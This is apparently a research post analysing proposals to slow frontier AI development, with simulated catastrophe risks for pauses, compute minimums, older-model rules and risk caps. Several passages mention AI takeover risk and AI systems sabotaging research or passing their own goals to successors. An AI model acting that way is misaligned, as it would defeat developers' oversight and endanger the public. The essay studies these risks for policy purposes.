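In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

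A slowdown needs a rule that companies can follow and inspectors can check. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed four such rules for the United States. Gan has since simulated versions of all four.

### Four options and their costs

| Option | What the rule requires | Cost in the takeoff model |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies stop improving their models, including internal ones | One-off delay |
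| Compute minimums | At least 70% of chips serve outside customers and 25% do published safety research | Constant proportional cost |
| Older-model rule | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may do AI research | A lag in the feedback loop, similar to a per-cycle check |
| Risk cap | Each company keeps its assessed risk per month below a set level | Varies with the danger |

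The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap. A government could impose one quickly by requiring companies to use all their chips to serve customers.

The compute minimums leave 5% of chips for capabilities research. A regulator would find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, because much research is both and the company knows more about its work than the regulator does. The proposal therefore relies on publication, so that a company doing capabilities research on its safety chips would pay for the work and share the results with every competitor. But if companies had to publish everything, they might keep their best code and algorithms out of safety experiments, making those experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a 5% minimum for safety research, small enough that losing all of it to capabilities research would be acceptable, and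 raising it once the publication rules work.

Another loophole is that a company could have a customer generate training data on the customer's chips and send it back. To close this loophole, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' conversations. The government could adjust the minimums as it measured capabilities. If it tightened them as AI improved, they would become a rising cost.

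The older-model rule has two further benefits. It delays the point at which AI systems could sabotage research or train their successors to share their own goals, and the public could use a model before it did any AI research. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that capabilities would build up without real-world evidence about alignment, and that regulators would struggle to define the end of training.

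Under the risk cap, independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for the coming period. The AI Futures Project supposes, for example, that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40%. Spread over 18 months and three companies, that is just under 1% per company per month. The proposal acknowledges that this is an enormous risk to permit. By comparison, US aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion per flight hour.

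Other 2026 proposals impose similar kinds of cost. IFP, a US think tank, would set thresholds for risky automated AI research and encourage companies that crossed them to move resources to other work, such as serving customers. This is a proportional cost that starts at the threshold. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement among the principles in Amodei's November follow-up. A speed limit imposes a rising cost if r is above 1.

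### The AI Futures Project's simulations

The AI Futures Project simulated the compute minimums and the older-model rule in its takeoff model. It assumed that the minimums begin when AI fully automates software engineering, and that published safety research speeds up capabilities as much as another 5% of chips would. Both rules lengthen the takeoff. The older-model rule allows faster progress than the minimums at low capability levels and slower progress at high levels. Starting the minimums earlier adds more time before full automation of software engineering, but less time after it.

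Gan's equation for research with growing computing power gives a rough estimate of the first effect. If the minimums cut capabilities research from half of the chips to the equivalent of a tenth, and the stock of chips doubles every six months, an 18-month takeoff would last about 28 months.

Although the minimums are simpler, the AI Futures Project prefers a well-run risk cap. As explained earlier, a constant share causes most of its delay while AI is still fairly weak. The cap also encourages companies to take measures that reduce risk more than slowing down does. If a company caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor, slowing research would help a little, but withdrawing the model would help much more. A company under a cap would also gain from using safer, less efficient methods, such as designs that keep the model's reasoning readable.

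These benefits depend on good assessors. Companies would press them to report low risks, and a hostile government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share of chips applies to every company equally, and cheating on it is easier to prove. A cap on near-term risk may also give companies too little reason to do long-run alignment research.

The AI Futures Project also applies its criticism of constant shares to the older-model rule. This is puzzling, because in the project's own simulations that rule slows the later stages more than the minimums do.

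### Danger from standing still and from moving forward

To compare the rules by how much risk they remove, Gan adds danger to the takeoff model:

danger per month = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is capability and dF/dt is how fast it grows. h(F) is the danger of operating a system at that level for a month, even if nobody improves it. k(F) is the danger of each step forward, such as a new training run going wrong. S is safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of danger. If H is the total danger over the takeoff, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

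Gan compares this to climbing a mountain. A slower climb means more days exposed to cold and thin air, while the risk of a fall depends on the distance climbed. Slowing AI development helps only if people use the time to learn more about safety. Otherwise, crossing a range of capability at half speed would double the danger from operating the systems and leave the danger from each increase in capability unchanged.

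Half of the safety progress in the model needs no dedicated chips, and the rest has diminishing returns to the share of chips it gets. At the usual 5% share, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of the remaining danger at each later level. Safety knowledge grows about 1.6 times as fast at a 25% share as at 5%, and 2.7 times as fast if safety gets every chip.

Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's example, which has an 18-month takeoff, a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and a 40% chance with a year of extra safety work. These numbers are judgements, not estimates from data. Gan also assumes that the two kinds of danger contribute equally at full speed, and that three-quarters of the total danger falls in the upper half of the capability range. The developer takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point, so most of the danger comes in the last three months.

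### How much risk each rule removes

Gan tuned each rule that slows research to delay no milestone by more than a year. Each pause starts in the month when it removes the most risk. The last column shows how the chance of catastrophe would change if safety research achieved nothing.

| Rule | Chance of catastrophe (75% at full speed) | Largest delay (months) | Change if safety research is useless (percentage points) |
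|---|---|---|---|
| Compute minimums: 7.7% for capabilities research, 25% for safety | 16% | 12 | +5.4 |
| One-year pause, with research chips moved to safety | 20% | 12 | −4.9 |
| Larger safety share taken only from customers | 46% | 0 | 0 |
| One-year pause, with all chips serving customers | 63% | 12 | −3.6 |
| Risk cap | 64.5% | 12 | Takeoff never finishes |
| Research only with models at least 21 months old | 68% | 12 | +16.8 |

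Risk depends more on how the chips are used in the meantime than on whether the developer pauses or slows. The two pauses differ in risk by more than 40 percentage points, while the pause with extra safety research and the compute minimums differ by only four. Moving chips from customers to safety reduces risk by 29 points without delaying any milestone.

The minimums do well because safety research gets a quarter of the chips for 30 months, and AI systems are fairly weak for most of that time. By the end, safety knowledge has cut the final system's danger to about 1.5% of its unprotected level, compared with 21% at full speed. The older-model rule adds delay late, when staying at the same capability level is already dangerous, and gives safety research no extra chips. The 21-month age it requires is also far above the AI Futures Project's nine months.

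If safety research is useless, the minimums and the older-model rule increase the risk by exposing the world to each system for longer. An early pause still reduces the risk slightly, because the first system is fairly safe and faster progress afterwards shortens the time spent at the most dangerous levels.

The cap's poor result also depends on the assumptions, and Gan reran the comparison with nine others about safety research and later danger. The minimums always lowered the chance of catastrophe, by 15 to 71 points. The cap's effect ranged from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise. It can raise the risk because weak safety research forces the developer to slow down so much that the danger accumulates for years. A monthly cap also allows a high total risk. At Gan's setting of about 1.6% per company per month, three companies could run a combined risk of 77% over 30 months without exceeding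 the cap, slightly more than the risk at full speed.

### Learning first, then developing

Gan also looks for a policy that keeps danger under the cap and finishes within a year of the original date. At its final level, an unprotected system would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, even if its capabilities had stopped growing, so safety knowledge must reduce the danger by that factor. This would take 17 months with every chip on safety research. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both targets.

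The policy that comes closest is to learn first and then replay. The developer stops capabilities research and puts all its chips into safety. It then uses the replay identity to follow its original path with a smaller share of its chips, and the remaining chips can go to safety or customers.

Customers are worse off under this policy. Gan measures the value of their service as the square root of the quality of the AI times the chips that serve them, and compares the total with what they would have received at full speed.

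| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Delay (months) | Customer value lost over two years | Customer value lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare chips into safety | 2% | 12 | 100% | 13% |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to a 5% safety share | 9% | 12 | 51% | 4.7% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% of chips into safety | 8% | 7.5 | 52% | 4.1% |

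The losses look small over five years because most of the value comes at the end, when AI is far better and chips are plentiful. For a company that depends on customer revenue to buy chips, the two-year figures may matter more. The losses are larger if the takeoff is slower. With a 36-month takeoff, the policy in the top row would lose 43% of five-year value because customers would wait four years for any service.

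A constant split of chips can come close to these results. Gan simulated one that gives 8% to capabilities research, 50% to safety and 42% to customers. It delays no milestone by more than 11.5 months and reduces customer value by 45% over two years and 5.2% over five. It lowers the chance of catastrophe under all ten sets of assumptions, though it allows a monthly danger about ten times as high as Gan's cap.

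### Early months and late months

The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late in a takeoff, but in Gan's baseline an early month is worth more. Suppose that the developer pauses for a short time and then resumes exactly its old pace. The net reduction in total danger per month of pause is

m × A − w

In the table, m is the rate at which safety knowledge grows, A is the total remaining danger, and w is the danger per month of pausing with the current system. The table applies Gan's formulas with the usual safety share. The total danger at full speed is 1.39 in these units, so a one-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points.

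| Month in which the pause starts | Danger removed from later months | Danger added by waiting | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 9 | 0.112 | 0.009 | 0.103 |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

Pausing at the start produces safety knowledge that makes every later stage safer, and waiting while the system is weak adds almost no risk. A pause starting after month 16 does more harm than good, because by month 17 little future danger remains to reduce and the current system is already very dangerous.

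The AI Futures Project's argument for pausing late relies partly on smarter AI being more useful for safety research. Gan tests this in a model where safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff. With that change alone, the best time to begin a year's pause is still the start of the takeoff. If half of all early safety knowledge also becomes obsolete by the end, the best time moves to month nine. Waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points more than pausing at once. With a 36-month takeoff, the gain from waiting rises to about six points.

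Time late in the takeoff is much more valuable if danger continues afterward, because knowledge gained at the end also reduces the later risk. In that version of Gan's model, the cap lowers the chance of catastrophe by 52 percentage points instead of 10. The cap beats the compute minimums in two of the ten versions, one where safety research gets more productive as capability rises and one where it gets more productive as the stock of chips grows.

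The AI Futures Project also argues that going too quickly is more dangerous late in the takeoff. Gan's baseline leaves this out, since a step of a given size is equally dangerous at any speed. Suppose instead that the danger per month rises with the square of the speed, as k × (dF/dt)². A small gain dF takes a time of dF divided by the speed, so its danger is k × dF/dt × dF. Halving the speed then halves the danger of each step, and the reduction is largest where progress is fastest, which is usually late. Whether extra time is more valuable late in the takeoff therefore depends largely on whether haste itself causes accidents. The halts and missed warnings of 2026 suggest that it does, but they don't show how large the effect is.

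An early slowdown also has a practical advantage, because a government that plans to wait for the dangerous stage may change its mind or recognise that stage too late.

### A leader that slows alone

In the simulations so far, every developer has obeyed the rule. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described how, when one does not, each company may want everyone to slow down but lose its position if it slows alone. The standard model shows how quickly that loss happens.

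Suppose that a leader is L months ahead of a rival on the same path, with both stocks of chips fixed. The leader starts paying a constant cost that leaves a fraction s of its speed. After t months, it has covered s × t months of the path, and the rival has reached the point t − L. The rival draws level when t − L = s × t, so

t = L / (1 − s)

A leader running at 80% of its normal speed would lose a four-month lead in 20 months and an eight-month lead in 40. If a leader that is L months ahead pauses once for D months, its lead permanently shrinks to L − D months. If D is longer than L, the rival overtakes it during the pause.

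The leader may reach an important milestone before the rival catches up. By then, a constant cut in its productivity will have shortened its lead by as many months as it delayed the milestone. Over the twenty software doublings used earlier, a 20% cut would erase even an eight-month lead at r = 0.8, but would leave more than half of a four-month lead at r = 1.6.

The remaining months matter more when feedback is strong. At r = 1.6, the leader still improves its software a millionfold in six and a half months despite the 20% safety cost. By then, a rival that started four months behind would have improved its own software only about eightfold.

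Growing computing power also limits the loss. If chips double every six months, the leader can cut its research computing by 37% without ever falling more than four months behind its original path. The limit is eight months for a 60% cut and a year for a 75% cut. If chips double only once a year, cuts of 21%, 37% and 50% have these same limits.

The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months in raw capability, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. Much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States, and it would have nothing new to copy if US development stopped. These figures imply that China would advance at one-third to two-thirds of its usual speed by itself.

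A partial slowdown would slow the rival for the same reason. If the rival's speed falls in proportion to the leader's, the rival catches up in 12/(1 − s) months, where s is the leader's speed as a fraction of full speed. A permanent 20% slowdown would then take five years to use up the lead, instead of 20 to 40 months. This calculation rests on a single rough estimate that catching up takes one year, which Gan's simulations of two countries also assume. The delay of about ten months from the AI Futures Project's compute minimums would fit within that year, with about two months to spare.

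Security also affects this comparison, because a rival that can steal the leader's models gets the results of racing ahead almost at once. The AI Futures Project suggests that a US company could have a larger lead at superhuman capability if it slowed down while improving its security. It also proposes trusted risk assessments to resolve the dilemma between companies, since each could then slow down in small steps while checking whether the others did the same.

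### Slowdown or pause?

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who compares pausing AI development to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing it to choosing not to attach a rocket engine.

The best argument for a slowdown is that it gains time without giving up other goals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on how people build and govern it. He calls a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes safe development is possible. A slowdown also lets researchers study stronger systems as they arrive, which helps if they can learn only so much from today's models. Unlike a halt, it doesn't require anyone to decide when to stop or to prove that restarting is safe.

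A supporter of pausing can answer that the last point applies equally to a slowdown. Somebody still has to choose the speed, and developers that keep going need evidence that the next step is safe as much as developers that have stopped. If a pause shows that further safety work needs stronger AI, developers can then resume slowly.

One argument for a pause is that it is easier to verify that a company is training nothing than that it is using exactly 25% of its chips for safety. Another is that, in Gan's simulations, an early pause is the only kind of delay that reduces risk even when safety research fails. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also argues that a US pause on AI research would buy time and show China that the United States was serious about an international deal. He would resume research only if talks failed and China seemed determined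 to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

Both options depend on legislation. A reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal estimated that an enforceable US rule would take four to six years, which could be too late. Another replied that Congress had passed emergency laws within days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the Covid-19 pandemic. Companies can act sooner voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei's November essay disclosed a training delay at Anthropic.

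Much of the disagreement is about how much time safety needs. If a year of well-used time is enough, the United States could spend its lead on either a pause or a slowdown, and Gan's results suggest that the share of chips given to safety would matter more than which one it chose. Lifland thinks very low risk requires many years. No lead is that long, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

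The AI Futures Project's plan for such an agreement, Plan A, would pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top human experts. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the project thinks verification is feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The project puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%.
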